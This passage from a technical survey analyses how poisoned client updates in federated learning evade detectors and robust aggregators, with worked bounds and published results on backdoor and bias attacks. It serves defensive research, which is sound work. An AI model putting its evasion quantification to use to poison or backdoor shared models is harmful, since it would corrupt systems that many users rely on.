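A method that can learn more flexible shapes than a ball might fit the region of honest updates better. Statisticians study this problem as density level set estimation. If p is the probability density of benign data, the detector should accept a point u when p(u) is above some threshold and reject it otherwise. *Learning to Detect Cyber Attacks* (2024) justifies this rule on the grounds that anomalies are rare compared with normal data. It also notes that most methods for estimating level sets rely on strong assumptions, such as a smooth boundary, that are hard to verify in practice.

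Rigollet and Vert (2009), in *Optimal rates for plug-in estimators of density level sets*, worked out how fast the error can fall as the number of data points n grows. They measure error by the volume that an estimate puts on the wrong side, counting a point more heavily the further its density is from the threshold. For densities with a basic degree of smoothness that cross the threshold at a steady slope, the best possible worst-case error shrinks as

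n^(−2/(2 + d))

Halving the error then takes 64 times as many data points in ten dimensions and about 2 × 10¹⁵ times as many in a hundred. (The analysis leaves out a threshold of zero, which corresponds to finding the full support of the data and has different rates.)

This weakens one of Hussein and Anwar's arguments for one-class SVMs, that they draw a boundary directly instead of estimating a density. A worst-case lower bound applies to every estimator, including those that skip density estimation. An SVM can beat the bound only when the data have structure beyond smoothness.

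The standard rates treat d as fixed while n grows. In federated learning the dimension is far larger than the sample, so McDonald (2017), in *Minimax density estimation for growing dimension*, is closer to the mark. He let d grow along with n and found that the best worst-case error in estimating a density is of the order

(dᵈ ÷ n^β)^(1/(2β + d))

where β measures how smooth the density is. With fifty points and β = 2, the fraction inside the brackets passes 1 between four and five coordinates. McDonald showed that the error goes to zero if d grows slightly more slowly than log n, and the natural logarithm of fifty is 3.9. These are asymptotic results with unspecified constants, so they don't give an exact limit for fifty updates. Still, four coordinates is a very long way from a million.

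Some structured data allow faster rates. Vandermeulen, Tai and Aragam (2024), in *Dimension-independent rates for structured neural density estimation*, consider data in which each coordinate depends directly on only a few others, as a pixel depends mostly on its neighbours. If at most r coordinates all depend directly on one another, the error can fall as n^(−1/(2 + r)) instead of the usual n^(−1/(2 + d)). They give evidence that r is typically small and constant for images, sound, video and text.

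The Gaussian model has the simplest structure of this kind, since its coordinates are independent and r is 1, but detection is still hard there. A rate describes how the error falls as data accumulate, not how large it is with fifty updates. Even perfect knowledge of the density would fix the false alarms but not help much with detecting malicious updates. The density depends only on the distance from m, so its level set is a ball around m, and accepting everything in that ball is the simple distance test that needed a shift of 65. A malicious shift much shorter than 65 still leaves most updates inside the ball.

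### When Deep SVDD maps everything to one point

Deep SVDD learns its own feature map instead of using a fixed distance measure, which exposes it to the collapse mentioned earlier, usually called hypersphere collapse.

*Constrained Adaptive Projection with Pretrained Features for Anomaly Detection* (2021) gives the simplest case. If all the network's weights are zero, it outputs the same constant c₀ for every input. If c₀ equals c, the average squared distance to c and the usual penalty on large weights are both zero, so no other solution can have a lower loss.

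Ruff and colleagues, who introduced Deep SVDD, proposed rules for the network's design that make this harder. *One-Class Classification* (2021), a survey, lists three of them:

- The centre stays fixed during training. A centre that can move may settle wherever a constant network sends its inputs.
- The layers have no bias terms, the constants that a layer adds to its output. With them, a network could set its last weights to zero and produce c from the biases alone.
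- The activation functions are unbounded. A bounded function can saturate at the same value for every input, and the next layer can then use that value as a bias.

The centre must also differ from the output of an all-zero network. Without biases and with the usual activation functions, that output is zero.

These rules stop the network from ignoring its input, but with fifty updates it can also memorise them. A single linear feature v·u, with no bias and a fixed centre at 1, shows how. Fifty training updates give fifty equations, v·uᵢ = 1, in a million unknowns. If m is short enough to ignore, the shortest solution is about v = (u₁ + … + u₅₀)/d. Every training update then lands exactly on the centre and the loss is zero. A new benign update lands within about 0.01 of zero, at a distance of 1 from the centre, and so does a malicious one with a modest shift. If m is as long as the noise, new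 benign updates land at about 0.98, closer but still 20 standard deviations from the centre. In both cases the feature satisfies all the rules, but the detector rejects every update it was not trained on.

Other remedies change the loss that the network minimises. *Simple and Effective Prevention of Mode Collapse in Deep One-Class Classification* proposes two penalties that discourage a constant output, and a scheme that adjusts their weight during training. One penalty makes the network distinguish real examples from injected random noise, and the other applies when the outputs within a batch become too similar. *Mitigating poisoning attacks in federated learning through deep one-class classification* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses noise injection in a Deep SVDD detector for client updates, trained with the help of a small trusted dataset. But telling updates from random noise is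 a different task from telling honest updates from malicious ones, because an attacker who slightly alters a real update will produce something that looks much more like an update than like noise.

*DASVDD* (2021) adds an autoencoder, a network that compresses each input to a short code and then tries to reconstruct the input from it. A constant code can't reconstruct different inputs, so collapse now increases the reconstruction error, and the centre no longer has to stay fixed. The method needs a setting to balance reconstruction against compactness, and *DASVDD* acknowledges that a poor choice can make the model optimise only one of them. With only fifty training updates, the model could also achieve both by memorising the updates. The code need only identify which of the fifty updates it came from, and fifty slightly different codes can all sit very close to the centre. A sufficiently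 large decoder could then reproduce each update from its code without learning anything that applies to the next client's update.

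## How far can an undetected update move the model, and do other defences limit it better?

An undetected malicious update can do harm when the model has a million coordinates, because changes too small to notice in any one coordinate add up to a long vector, and these changes accumulate over successive rounds. Rules that replace the average with a median have much the same weakness, so the problem is not limited to SVMs.

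### A long shift inside the ball

Suppose a malicious update differs from m by 0.3 in every coordinate and has no noise of its own. No single coordinate looks unusual, because an honest client's value differs from m by more than 0.3 about three times in four. But over a million coordinates the shift has a length of 300. The SVDD ball around fifty honest updates has a radius of about 990 and a centre about 141 from m. The malicious update is only about 332 from that centre, so it falls well inside the ball, in the empty space enclosed by the shell where honest updates lie.

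This is consistent with the earlier result that a distance test flags half of all malicious updates at a shift of 65, because that calculation gave malicious updates the same noise as honest ones, so the shift pushed them outwards. An attacker can leave the noise out. The server could respond by rejecting updates that are too close to the centre, but an update at a normal distance can still contain a long shift. By Pythagoras, an update 1,000 from m may consist of noise of length 954 and a shift of 300 at right angles to it.

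This shift can do more damage than honest noise, even though the noise is longer, because the shift's changes to the parameters can all push a score the same way. For small changes, the score that a model gives to the label "cat" for some image changes by the sum of each parameter's change times the score's sensitivity to that parameter. Honest noise has random signs, so most of the terms cancel. If the score is equally sensitive to every parameter, a million random changes of typical size 1 have about the same effect as a change of 1,000 in one parameter. A million changes of 0.3 that all push the score the same way have the effect of a change of 300,000.

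### Small biases over many rounds

Suppose ten of the fifty clients send this shift and the server averages all fifty updates. The shift moves the average by 300 × 10/50 = 60. Noise from the forty honest clients adds a random error of length √(40 × 1,000,000)/50, or about 126. In a single round, the random error is about twice as long as the bias from the attackers.

The noise in different rounds is independent, so after t rounds the random error has a length of about 126√t. The bias points the same way every round, so it grows to 60t. The two are equal at t = (126/60)², or about 4.4, so the bias is larger from the fifth round on.

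| Rounds | Accumulated bias | Accumulated random error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 126 |
| 5 | 300 | 283 |
| 20 | 1,200 | 566 |
| 100 | 6,000 | 1,265 |
| 500 | 30,000 | 2,828 |

Even the first row understates the effect of the bias, because the random error is spread over a million directions. Along the direction of the shift, the random error is typically 0.13, while the bias is 60.

The bias eventually levels off because honest clients train from the displaced model and their updates pull it back. If each round undoes 1% of the displacement, the bias settles at 60/0.01 = 6,000 and the random error at about 900.

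Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, proved that a lasting error is unavoidable for any rule that ignores which client sent what in earlier rounds. They considered problems in which the loss is shaped like a bowl and has a single minimum. For any such rule there is a problem where the final loss stays above the minimum by at least a constant times

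(malicious share × total variance of an honest update) ÷ curvature of the bowl

In the Gaussian model, the total variance is d. The proof requires at least 4(1 + log t) attackers for t rounds. For 500 rounds that is 29 attackers, so the proof doesn't cover the example with ten.

### Room that grows with the model

The radius of the ball is close to √d, so a larger model allows a larger malicious shift. El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault (2018), in *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium*, found that the largest possible shift grows at least as fast as √d for Krum and similar rules, which choose updates by their distances to one another.

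Their argument rests on the fact that distance can't distinguish a small disagreement in every coordinate from a large one in a single coordinate. Honest updates differ slightly in every coordinate, and over d coordinates these differences add up to a distance proportional to √d. A malicious update can therefore differ from the honest average by order √d in one coordinate, match it in all the others, and still pass. In the Gaussian model, this means a change of several hundred in a coordinate where honest clients differ by about 1.

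Changing the norm changes which malicious updates escape detection, but it does not solve the problem. With an Lₖ distance, the amount an attacker can change a single coordinate undetected grows as d^(1/k), so Manhattan distance (k = 1) allows a larger change than Euclidean distance (k = 2), and a large k allows less. If the server uses the largest coordinate difference as its distance, no single coordinate can stand out, but the attacker can change every coordinate by nearly as much as the largest honest difference.

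El Mhamdi and colleagues tested the attack on a digit-reading network with about 80,000 parameters, using 30 honest and 27 malicious clients. The attack stopped after 50 epochs, but the network trained with Krum failed to recover over the next 950. On small colour photographs, with a million parameters, 21 honest clients and 18 malicious ones, a continuous attack reduced accuracy under Krum by 33%. A related rule, which picks the update with the smallest total distance to the others, produced no useful model. Nearly half the clients were malicious in these tests. Even with 9 malicious clients out of 39, the attack defeated both rules on the digits, unless the learning rate was so low that training became uselessly slow.

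Their remedy, Bulyan, first selects updates with a rule such as Krum, then averages the selected values closest to the median in each coordinate. They proved that this keeps each coordinate within about the ordinary spread of honest values if fewer than a quarter of the clients are malicious. With 9 attackers out of 39 clients, Bulyan did as well as averaging the honest updates alone. But limiting each coordinate separately still allows a large total error. If each of a million coordinates can be off by 1, the whole update can be off by √d, or 1,000.

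### Harm within the honest spread

Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019), in *A Little Is Enough*, showed that changes within this limit can sharply reduce a model's accuracy. They first had every client shift every parameter by half a standard deviation, with no defence on the server. Accuracy fell from 59.6% to 28.4% on small colour photographs and from 96.1% to 89.0% on digits.

They then made only 20% of the clients malicious and had them shift each parameter by one standard deviation, a change that would have a length of 1,000 in the Gaussian model. Accuracy on the photographs fell by 66% under Krum, 52% under Bulyan, and 45% under the trimmed mean, which discards extreme values in each coordinate and averages the rest, relative to accuracy without an attack. It fell by only 28% under plain averaging.

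Backdoors required even smaller changes. In this experiment, 12 of the 51 clients were malicious and kept every parameter within 0.2 standard deviations of the mean. Under all three defences, a small pattern in the corner of an image made the digit network give the attacker's label almost every time, while accuracy on ordinary digits fell by less than one percentage point. On photographs, the pattern worked 81% to 95% of the time, and ordinary accuracy fell by 4 to 8 points. Under plain averaging, it worked 37% of the time on digits and 7% on photographs.

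Plain averaging did best because it diluted the malicious updates with all the honest ones, whereas Krum selected a malicious update and applied it undiluted. Averaging still isn't safe, because a stronger version of the backdoor reached 100% against it on digits, and one oversized update can completely control the average.

In all these experiments, every client's data came from the same distribution. Baruch and colleagues suggest that models trained on photographs were easier to attack than models trained on digits because honest clients' updates vary more on a harder task, which lets a malicious update deviate further without being detected. If so, non-IID data would let it deviate further still.

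### Medians and trimmed means

Robust aggregators, such as Krum, medians and trimmed means, are designed to compute an average that a minority of clients can't move far, even if those clients are Byzantine, meaning they may send anything. They don't label clients as benign or malicious. The geometric median, another robust aggregator, is the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates.

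The table shows how far ten malicious clients out of fifty can move the global model under each defence, using the Gaussian model of updates. The first column of figures is for the shift of 0.3 per coordinate without noise, and the second is for the most damaging updates. The ball in the second row was fitted to a separate set of honest updates from the same round, and its radius was widened to 1,010 so that it accepts about half of new honest updates.

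| Rule | Movement under a shift of 0.3 per coordinate | Largest possible movement |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 60 | unlimited |
| Average of the updates inside a ball of radius 1,010 | more than 60, since some honest updates drop out | several hundred |
| Trimmed mean (without the ten highest and ten lowest values) | about 100 | about 420 |
| Geometric median | about 225 | about 255 |
| Median of each coordinate | about 230 | about 320 |
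| Krum | 300 | at least 1,270 |

If ten of the fifty clients send very large values in a coordinate, the median falls at about the 62nd percentile of the forty honest values, which is 0.32 standard deviations above their mean. Over a million coordinates, the median's limit is therefore 0.32 × √1,000,000 = 320 standard deviations. The other finite limits are also proportional to √d. Krum does worst because it keeps only one update, and the noiseless malicious updates are closer to the honest ones than the honest ones are to each other.

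Other distributions of honest updates can be less favourable. Let ε be the malicious share of the clients, and suppose that honest updates have a variance of at most 1 in every direction. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates*, cite proofs that the median, the trimmed mean and the geometric median all have a worst-case error of at least order

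√(εd)

which is about 447 for our example if we ignore the constant. An SVM boundary is therefore not unusual in leaving room proportional to √d.

Medians can also distort training when nobody is attacking. Karimireddy and colleagues trained on digits in which half the examples belonged to one class, a quarter to a second, and so on. Krum and the medians treated updates from the rare classes as outliers, and the model learned only the two most common digits.

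### Spectral filtering

A better bound is possible if the server looks for directions in which the updates vary too much. Spectral filtering works as follows:

1. Compute the average of the updates and the direction in which they vary most.
2. If the variance in that direction is below a threshold, stop and return the average.
3. Otherwise, remove updates at random, with a probability proportional to their distance from the average along that direction, and start again.

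This works because attackers can't move the average without adding variance. If a share ε of the clients has a shift mu, the average moves by ε‖mu‖ and the variance along mu rises by ε(1 − ε)‖mu‖². If the filter keeps the variance below λ, the attackers can move the average by at most

√(λε ÷ (1 − ε))

which does not contain d. With λ = 1 and a fifth of the clients malicious, the limit is 0.5, compared with several hundred for the medians. The proofs cover attackers who spread their shifts over several directions too, and give a bound of order √ε.

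However, a filter can use λ = 1 only if it has enough updates to measure the variance. With fifty updates in a million dimensions, each update is nearly at right angles to the rest, and the measured variance in the directions they span is about d/n = 20,000. A threshold below that would discard honest updates even without an attack. Raising λ to 20,000 raises the limit on the movement from 0.5 to 71. Published filters also set the threshold at about 4.5 to 9 times the honest variance, which raises the limit to between 150 and 210. That is still better than the medians, but only by a factor of about two. If honest updates vary mainly in a few directions, the filter can estimate the variance much better from fifty updates, and its advantage over the medians is larger.

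Zhu and colleagues derived a lower bound that shows the same limitation. In units of one client's noise, no rule can guarantee an error below order

√(ε + d/n)

In our example, ε is 0.2 and d/n is 20,000. With spectral filtering, the error due to the attack no longer depends on the dimension, but the error due to having few clients remains. In their setting, clients reuse the same data in every round, so this sampling error doesn't average out over time as it does in the Gaussian model.

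### The cost of filtering and the attack on blocks

The usual way to find the direction of greatest variance is to build a d × d covariance matrix, which would have a trillion entries here, and analyse it in about d³ operations. Choudhary, Kolluri and Saxena (2023), in *Attacking Byzantine Robust Aggregation in High Dimensions*, estimate that this would take one processor core about 150 seconds even with 10,000 coordinates. Published implementations therefore split each update into blocks of about 1,000 coordinates and filter each block separately.

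Choudhary and colleagues found that this shortcut loses the main advantage of the method. An attacker can introduce a small bias, of order √ε, in every block at once. The squares of these biases add up, so the total over c blocks is of order √(εc). With 1,000 blocks, that is about 32 times the bias of a single block. Because the number of blocks grows with the model, the total is again of order √(εd). In several of their experiments with a fifth of the vectors malicious, accuracy fell from over 80% to below 10%, whereas earlier attacks on the same defences had reduced it by less than 5%.

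Choudhary and colleagues call the computational obstacle fundamental, but it is much smaller when there are few clients. The direction of greatest variance always lies in the space that the updates span, so the server can find it from the same 50 × 50 table of inner products that an SVM uses. Filling in that table for n updates with d coordinates each takes about n²d operations. For 50 updates with a million coordinates, that is 2.5 billion operations, which take a few seconds at most. Choudhary and colleagues also give n²d as the running time of an approximate solution. The obstacle is more serious in ordinary centralised training, where n may be large too.

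Faster filters also exist. *Quantum Entropy Scoring for Fast Robust Mean Estimation and Improved Outlier Detection* (Dong, Hopkins and Li, 2019) showed in theory that a filter can reach the optimal error in time nearly proportional to nd, the size of the input. *A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator* (Lee, Kolluri and colleagues, 2025) introduced RandEigen, a practical filter designed in response to the attack on blocks. RandEigen looks for the direction of greatest variance in a small random projection of the updates and stops when the largest variance stops changing, so it needs no preset threshold.

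Lee and colleagues tested RandEigen with 100 clients, 20 of them malicious, on a network with about 260,000 parameters. Under the attack of Choudhary and colleagues, a digit-recognition network reached 9.8% accuracy with filtering in blocks and 93.4% with RandEigen, compared with 94.5% without any attack. RandEigen took about 2 seconds per round, while filtering in blocks took 37. In a test with 20 clients and a language model of about 134 million parameters, accuracy was 43.7% with filtering in blocks and 92.7% with RandEigen.

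These results are strong, but the attack targets filters that use blocks and fixed thresholds. RandEigen has neither, so the test doesn't show how it would fare against an attack designed for it. Lee and colleagues also note that an attack might achieve its goal with very little bias in each round, a case outside the scope of their defence.

The theoretical guarantee, moreover, is too loose to explain the results. It holds for malicious shares up to one twelfth and limits the expected bias to

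√20 × (2/ε + 2) × √(largest variance among the clean updates)

For a fixed ε, this bound doesn't depend directly on d, but its constant is about 121 when 8% of the clients are malicious, and it grows as that share falls. With fifty updates in the Gaussian model, the largest measured variance is about 20,000, so the bound is about 17,000. An honest update is only 1,000 from m, so the bound is useless in that case.

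Memory can also remain an obstacle. *Watermark Robustness and Radioactivity May Be at Odds in Federated Learning* (2025) reports still having to partition large layers when using RandEigen. Random projection can speed up other rules too. *Dimensionality Reduction for Robust Federated Learning* (2026) reports that random projection cut Krum's running time from about eight seconds to under a quarter of a second without changing the share of attackers Krum can tolerate.

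### When more data doesn't help

With enough updates, spectral filtering does become independent of d. For simpler rules, a large model can remain vulnerable however much data there is, as Hoang proved in *The poison of dimensionality* (2024). The theorem concerns poisoned examples in a training set instead of client updates. It covers linear and logistic regression with d parameters, trained on H honest and P poisoned examples. At each step, training combines the examples' gradients with either the geometric median or a clipped mean, which shortens long gradients before averaging them. If

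d ≥ 169H²/P²

then for any target model whatever, the attacker can almost certainly choose poisoned examples that make the target a resting point, where training stops if it gets there. (The theorem doesn't guarantee that training will get there.)

This is again because random vectors in high dimensions are nearly at right angles. Each honest gradient points mostly in a random direction, and only about 1/√d of its length contributes to the pull towards the correct model, so the combined pull of H honest examples is of order H/√d. The attacker can point all P poisoned gradients the same way, for a pull of order P, which outweighs the honest pull once P√d is well above H. To do this, the attacker must choose the examples' features as well as their labels. Hoang suggests that flipping labels alone is √d times less harmful.

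The condition holds for models with at least about 1.7 million parameters when there is one poisoned example per hundred honest ones, and for models with at least 2,704 when there is one per four. But the theorem also assumes honest features with no preferred direction, at least 1,024 parameters, and at least 6,272 × d × ln d honest examples, which is about 134 million even for the model with 2,704 parameters. Another version covers smaller datasets but requires at least 728√(H ln d) poisoned examples. Neither version applies to a round of fifty updates. The theorem does show that collecting more examples doesn't help these two rules if the share of poisoned ones stays the same.

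### Comparing clients with trusted data

A server with a small clean dataset can compare the clients' updates with its own. This can work even when most clients are malicious, which no rule based on the updates alone can guarantee. *High Dimensional Distributed Gradient Descent with Arbitrary Number of Byzantine Attackers* (Zhao and Wan, 2023) reviews several such defences. Some discard updates that are too far from the server's own, some weight clients by reputation, and some score each update by how well it reduces the loss on the clean data. The paper gives error bounds for these methods of order √(d/N), where N is the number of clean examples, which is hardly better than training on the clean data alone.

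The Gaussian model shows why distance from a trusted update is a weak test. If the clean dataset is as large as one client's, the server's update is also about 1,000 from m. An honest client's update is then about 1,414 from the server's, while the noiseless malicious update with a shift of 300 is about 1,044 from it. The malicious update therefore looks more trustworthy than the honest ones.

Zhao and Wan combine the two sources of information differently. Their method filters the client updates and finds the few directions in which the remaining updates vary most, because attackers could be hiding there. It uses the server's own update in those directions and the clients' average in all the others. In a later version of the paper with the same title, Liu, Huang and colleagues proved that the error no longer grows with √d, whatever the share of attackers, and that no method can improve on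 this error by more than a constant factor.

However, the guarantee needs a number of clients proportional to d. If we ignore the constants, a model with a million parameters and 80% honest clients would need about 1.25 million updates per round. The proof also assumes that all clients' data and the clean dataset come from the same distribution, and that the attacker doesn't know the clean data. Zhao and Wan explain that an attacker who knew the server's own update could arrange the malicious updates as a mirror image of the honest ones around it, and the server couldn't tell which group was honest.

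### Using each client's history

An attacker who relies on small biases adding up over many rounds must keep pushing in the same direction, and the server can look for this if it knows which client sent each update. Karimireddy and colleagues have each client send a running average of its updates, called worker momentum, which the server combines using a robust rule. Averaging reduces the noise in honest clients' updates but does not reduce a constant bias. They proved that training then converges despite the attackers.

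In the Gaussian model, suppose each running average is 90% the previous average and 10% the new update. If m barely changes from round to round, the noise in an honest client's running average settles at a length of about 229 instead of 1,000. A constant shift of 300 is now longer than the honest noise, so the malicious clients, which used to lie well inside the shell, lie outside it. With a weight of 99% on the previous average, the noise would shrink to about 71. The attacker can still add an undetected shift, but it must be much smaller.

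The proof assumes that the same clients stay malicious throughout. If the attackers can change in every round, Karimireddy and colleagues' lower bound applies to every algorithm, even those with memory. *Dynamic Byzantine-Robust Learning* (2024) simulated three clients that took turns as the attacker over 3,000 rounds. Training with worker momentum drifted towards worse solutions as the attack grew stronger. Registering clients in advance makes it harder to switch identities, but worker momentum still needs clients to take part repeatedly, and most phones don't.

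## How do real client updates differ from random noise?

Real client updates vary much more in some directions than in others, unlike updates in the Gaussian model. This unevenness can expose attacks that would go undetected if updates followed the Gaussian model. But part of the variation comes from differences between clients' data, which make honest updates look more like attacks.

### Effective dimension

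A covariance matrix describes how benign updates vary. Its eigenvectors are directions at right angles to one another, and the eigenvalue λ of each is the variance along it. The effective dimension is the sum of the eigenvalues (the trace of the matrix) divided by the largest one:

effective dimension = (λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λ_d) ÷ λ₁

In the Gaussian model every eigenvalue is 1, so the effective dimension is d. Suppose the total variance stays at 1,000,000, but ten directions hold 90% of it, with a variance of 90,000 each. The other 999,990 directions have a variance of about 0.1 each. The effective dimension falls to 1,000,000/90,000, or about 11.

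Hsu and colleagues' conditions for every training update to become a support vector require an effective dimension well above n log n, which is about 196 for fifty updates. At an effective dimension of 11, some updates may not be support vectors, so the error bound based on the number of support vectors may become useful again.

The one-class ball also excludes fewer honest updates. If updates varied only in the ten main directions, at most eleven points would normally determine the smallest ball around any set of them. A new honest update falls outside the ball around fifty others only if it is one of the points that determine the ball around all fifty-one. The probability of that is at most 11/51, or about 22%, compared with close to 100% in the Gaussian model.

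The simple distance test gets worse, however. Replacing d with 11 in the earlier formula gives a required shift of about 3.8 standard deviations along a main direction. Each standard deviation is now 300, so the shift must be about 1,100, which is longer than a typical honest client's noise. Distances no longer concentrate, but the extra spread is among honest updates, so it hides the attack.

A server that knows the ten main directions can remove them from each update and measure the length of what is left. The table compares the shifts that put the average malicious update three standard deviations above the average benign one.

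| Benign variation | What the server measures | Where the attack lies | Shift needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal in all directions | Distance from m | Anywhere | 65 |
| 90% in ten directions | Distance from m | Anywhere | about 1,100 |
| 90% in ten directions | Distance without the ten | Outside the ten | 21 |
| 90% in ten directions | Distance without the ten | Inside the ten | No shift is enough |

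Effective dimension also matters for robust aggregation. *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* (2026) notes that error bounds based on the largest eigenvalue can be up to √d times better than those based on total variance when variance is nearly equal in all directions. With an effective dimension of 11, the bounds improve by a factor of at most √11, or about 3.3.

### Do gradients really stay in a few directions?

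The best-known evidence comes from ordinary training on one machine. In *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace*, Gur-Ari, Roberts and Dyer (2018) trained several networks to sort images into ten classes and measured how much of the gradient's squared length lay in the ten directions where the loss curves most sharply. These directions are the leading eigenvectors of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. The share in these directions was small at first but soon rose close to 1.

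Azam, Hosseinalipour and colleagues (2022), in *Recycling Model Updates in Federated Learning*, studied how gradients change over time. They recorded a gradient in each epoch (a full pass through the data) and counted the principal components, the directions of greatest variation, that explained 95% or 99% of the variance. The count was often as low as a tenth of the number of gradients. One convolutional network had more parameters than a fully connected one but needed fewer components, so the count didn't depend only on model size.

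Neither experiment compared clients. *Adversarial Client Detection via Non-parametric Subspace Monitoring* (Xie, Xian and colleagues, 2023) came closer. It analyzed 2,500 updates from five clients that trained a digit-recognition network of 4.3 million parameters on similarly distributed data over 500 rounds. Far fewer than 2,500 components explained between 95% and 99.9% of the variance. The comparison is with the number of updates because 2,500 vectors can span at most 2,500 directions, however large the model is. But the analysis pooled all the rounds, so the clients may have differed in only a few directions, or they may just have differed little compared with how much honest updates changed during training.

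A detector that judges one round at a time depends on how clients' updates differ within that round. Edin, Kieffer and colleagues measured this for twenty clients in *Exploiting Correlations in Federated Learning* (2026). They trained LeNet (44,426 parameters) on images of digits and ResNet-18 (11.2 million parameters) on small colour photographs. In one of their compression schemes, the server periodically checks, for each layer, whether four directions capture at least 80% of the total squared length of the twenty updates. The four directions tended to reach that threshold for LeNet with IID data early in training, but often fell short for ResNet-18.

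Those measurements include the part that all the updates share, which makes the test easier to pass, but the 80% threshold is strict. In the Gaussian model with a short m, four directions would capture only a little over 20% of the squared length of twenty updates, so a network's updates can fail the test and still be far from random noise. Edin and colleagues advise designers to measure such correlations instead of assuming them. The same advice applies to detectors, since a low effective dimension within a round is plausible but not guaranteed.

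### Low-rank adapters

Clients send fewer parameters when they fine-tune a language model with low-rank adaptation (LoRA). The client leaves each large weight matrix W unchanged and learns a correction BA, the product of a tall, narrow matrix B and a short, wide matrix A. If W is 4,096 by 4,096 and the rank (the width of B) is 8, B and A together contain 65,536 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in W.

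A model with 32 layers and two such corrections per layer has about 4.2 million trainable parameters. If the full model has seven billion parameters, training only the corrections reduces d by a factor of about 1,700. In the Gaussian model, the shift needed in the distance test falls only as the fourth root of d, from about 596 to 93. With fifty clients, the ratio of coordinates to updates is still about 84,000, higher than for the small digit networks described earlier.

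Different clients' low-rank updates also need not lie in the same few directions. The analysis in *Subspace-Constrained Federated Learning with Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) projects each client's gradient onto a subspace that depends on that client's own factors. Fifty rank-8 corrections can have a combined rank of up to 400 in each weight matrix.

Comparing the factors directly can mislead a detector as well. Doubling B and halving A leaves the correction BA unchanged but moves the client's vector of factors a long way. Starting every client from the same factors limits this problem, though it does not prevent an attacker from rescaling them. An SVM can avoid it by using inner products of the corrections themselves. For two clients these equal

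trace[(B₁ᵀB₂)(A₂A₁ᵀ)]

where ᵀ swaps a matrix's rows and columns. Both brackets are 8 × 8 matrices, so the server never has to write out the full corrections.

Honest updates can also differ because clients with different hardware may use different ranks. *Preventing Rank Collapse in Federated Low-Rank Adaptation with Client Heterogeneity* (2026) shows that plain averaging then dilutes the directions that only high-rank clients train. If five of fifty clients use rank 16 and the rest use rank 8, averaging over all fifty shrinks the update in the extra directions to a tenth of those five clients' average. The five clients would also stand out to a detector, even if they were all honest. Both papers study training, not attacks, so they don't show how well SVMs detect poisoned adapters.

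### Honest clients with unusual data

Researchers usually create non-IID data by dividing a standard dataset unevenly among simulated clients. According to *Trustworthy Distributed Machine Learning in Cloud-Edge-IoT Systems* (2026), one of the most widely used methods is to draw the shares from a Dirichlet distribution, which produces random proportions that add up to 1. Lower values of its parameter alpha make the shares more uneven. If each client draws its own shares of ten classes, the average share is 10%, with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points at alpha = 10, 12 points at 0.5 and 21 points at 0.1.

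Differences in how much data clients hold affect the length of their updates. *Conflict, Feasibility, Faithfulness, Displacement* (Gwardys, Wojciechowski and colleagues, 2026) divided small colour photographs among twenty clients with alpha = 0.5. Depending on the random draw, the largest client had between 3 and 16.6 times as much data as the smallest, and took proportionally more training steps. At a ratio of 16.6, the largest client's update would be about four times as long as the smallest's if the steps pointed in independent directions, and nearly 17 times as long if they all pointed the same way.

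Even much smaller differences thicken the shell of the Gaussian model. If the length of honest noise varies by 10% between clients, the standard deviation of the squared distance from m rises from 1,414 to about 200,000, and the shift needed to change that squared distance by three standard deviations rises from 65 to about 775. Rescaling every update to the same length would remove this problem, but differences in direction would remain.

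Gwardys and colleagues varied alpha from 0.1 to 10 and found that honest updates pointed in more strongly opposing directions as the data became more uneven. The updates opposed each other most in a separate test in which each of five clients had two classes that no other client had. This is a problem for defences that treat opposing directions as a sign of malice. FLTrust, the defence by Cao and colleagues, discards any update that forms an angle of more than 90 degrees with the server's own update. Gangwal, Conti and Pauselli (2025) argue in *KeTS* that FLTrust fails on highly non-IID data because the server's clean dataset no longer resembles the clients' data.

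In the Gaussian model, we can represent an unusual honest client by adding an offset to m. A threshold loose enough to keep a client with an offset of 300 also keeps an attack with a shift of 300, because distance doesn't depend on why an update is unusual. A tighter threshold rejects the honest client, and the global model may then fail to learn rare classes, as in Karimireddy and colleagues' experiment with digits.

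The server can't rely on falling accuracy to reveal an attack either. In *Understanding Federated Learning from IID to Non-IID dataset* (2025), lowering alpha reduced accuracy from 69% to 55% with no attackers.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023) report in *FLTracer* that most earlier detectors flag too many honest clients, especially when data are non-IID. Their detector examines several features of each update and compares each client with its past behaviour. Across their non-IID tests, it caught more than 96.88% of malicious updates on average and flagged fewer than 2.67% of honest ones.

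With 45 honest clients and five attackers, those rates would mean catching about 4.8 attackers and removing up to 1.2 honest clients per round. The removals would do little harm if they fell on different honest clients each round. But removing the same one every round produces a false-positive rate of only 2.2%, and if that client has the only examples of some class, the model never learns that class. An average false-positive rate therefore needs a breakdown by client or by class.

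Comparing each client's updates with its own earlier ones, as FLTracer does in part, avoids treating a client as suspicious just because its data is unusual. Gangwal and colleagues rely entirely on this comparison. They assume that an honest client's updates keep pointing in roughly the same direction, and their defence reduces a client's trust score to zero if two consecutive updates are more than 90 degrees apart. In their tests, the final model was more accurate than with the best competing defence, by an average of over 24% on handwritten digits and over 14% on small pictures of clothing.

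The assumption may not hold for larger models. Edin and colleagues found strong similarity between a client's successive updates during two phases of LeNet's training, but for ResNet-18 the similarity weakened as clients took more local steps per round. In the Gaussian model with a very short m, two consecutive honest updates are equally likely to be more or less than 90 degrees apart, so the rule would reduce about half of the honest clients' scores to zero after one comparison.

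### Why a boundary goes stale

A boundary learned in one round may not fit later ones, because honest updates change with the global model. Even a small shift in m can put every honest update outside a tight boundary.

Convergence has the opposite effect because it usually makes updates shorter. Suppose the server knows m and sets its threshold to flag 5% of honest updates. It then catches half of the attackers at a shift of 48. If honest noise shrinks by 1%, the same threshold catches half of the attackers only at a shift of about 149, roughly three times as large, even though the drop in false alarms to almost zero might look like an improvement.

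Measuring angles instead of distances doesn't solve the problem. In *GShield* (Sameera K. M., Nicolazzo and colleagues, 2025), the server records how similar honest updates are in direction during opening rounds assumed to be free of attacks, then rejects later updates that don't fit this profile. *GShield* reports that removing malicious and low-quality clients raised accuracy on the attacked class by 43% to 65%, so a fixed profile can be useful.

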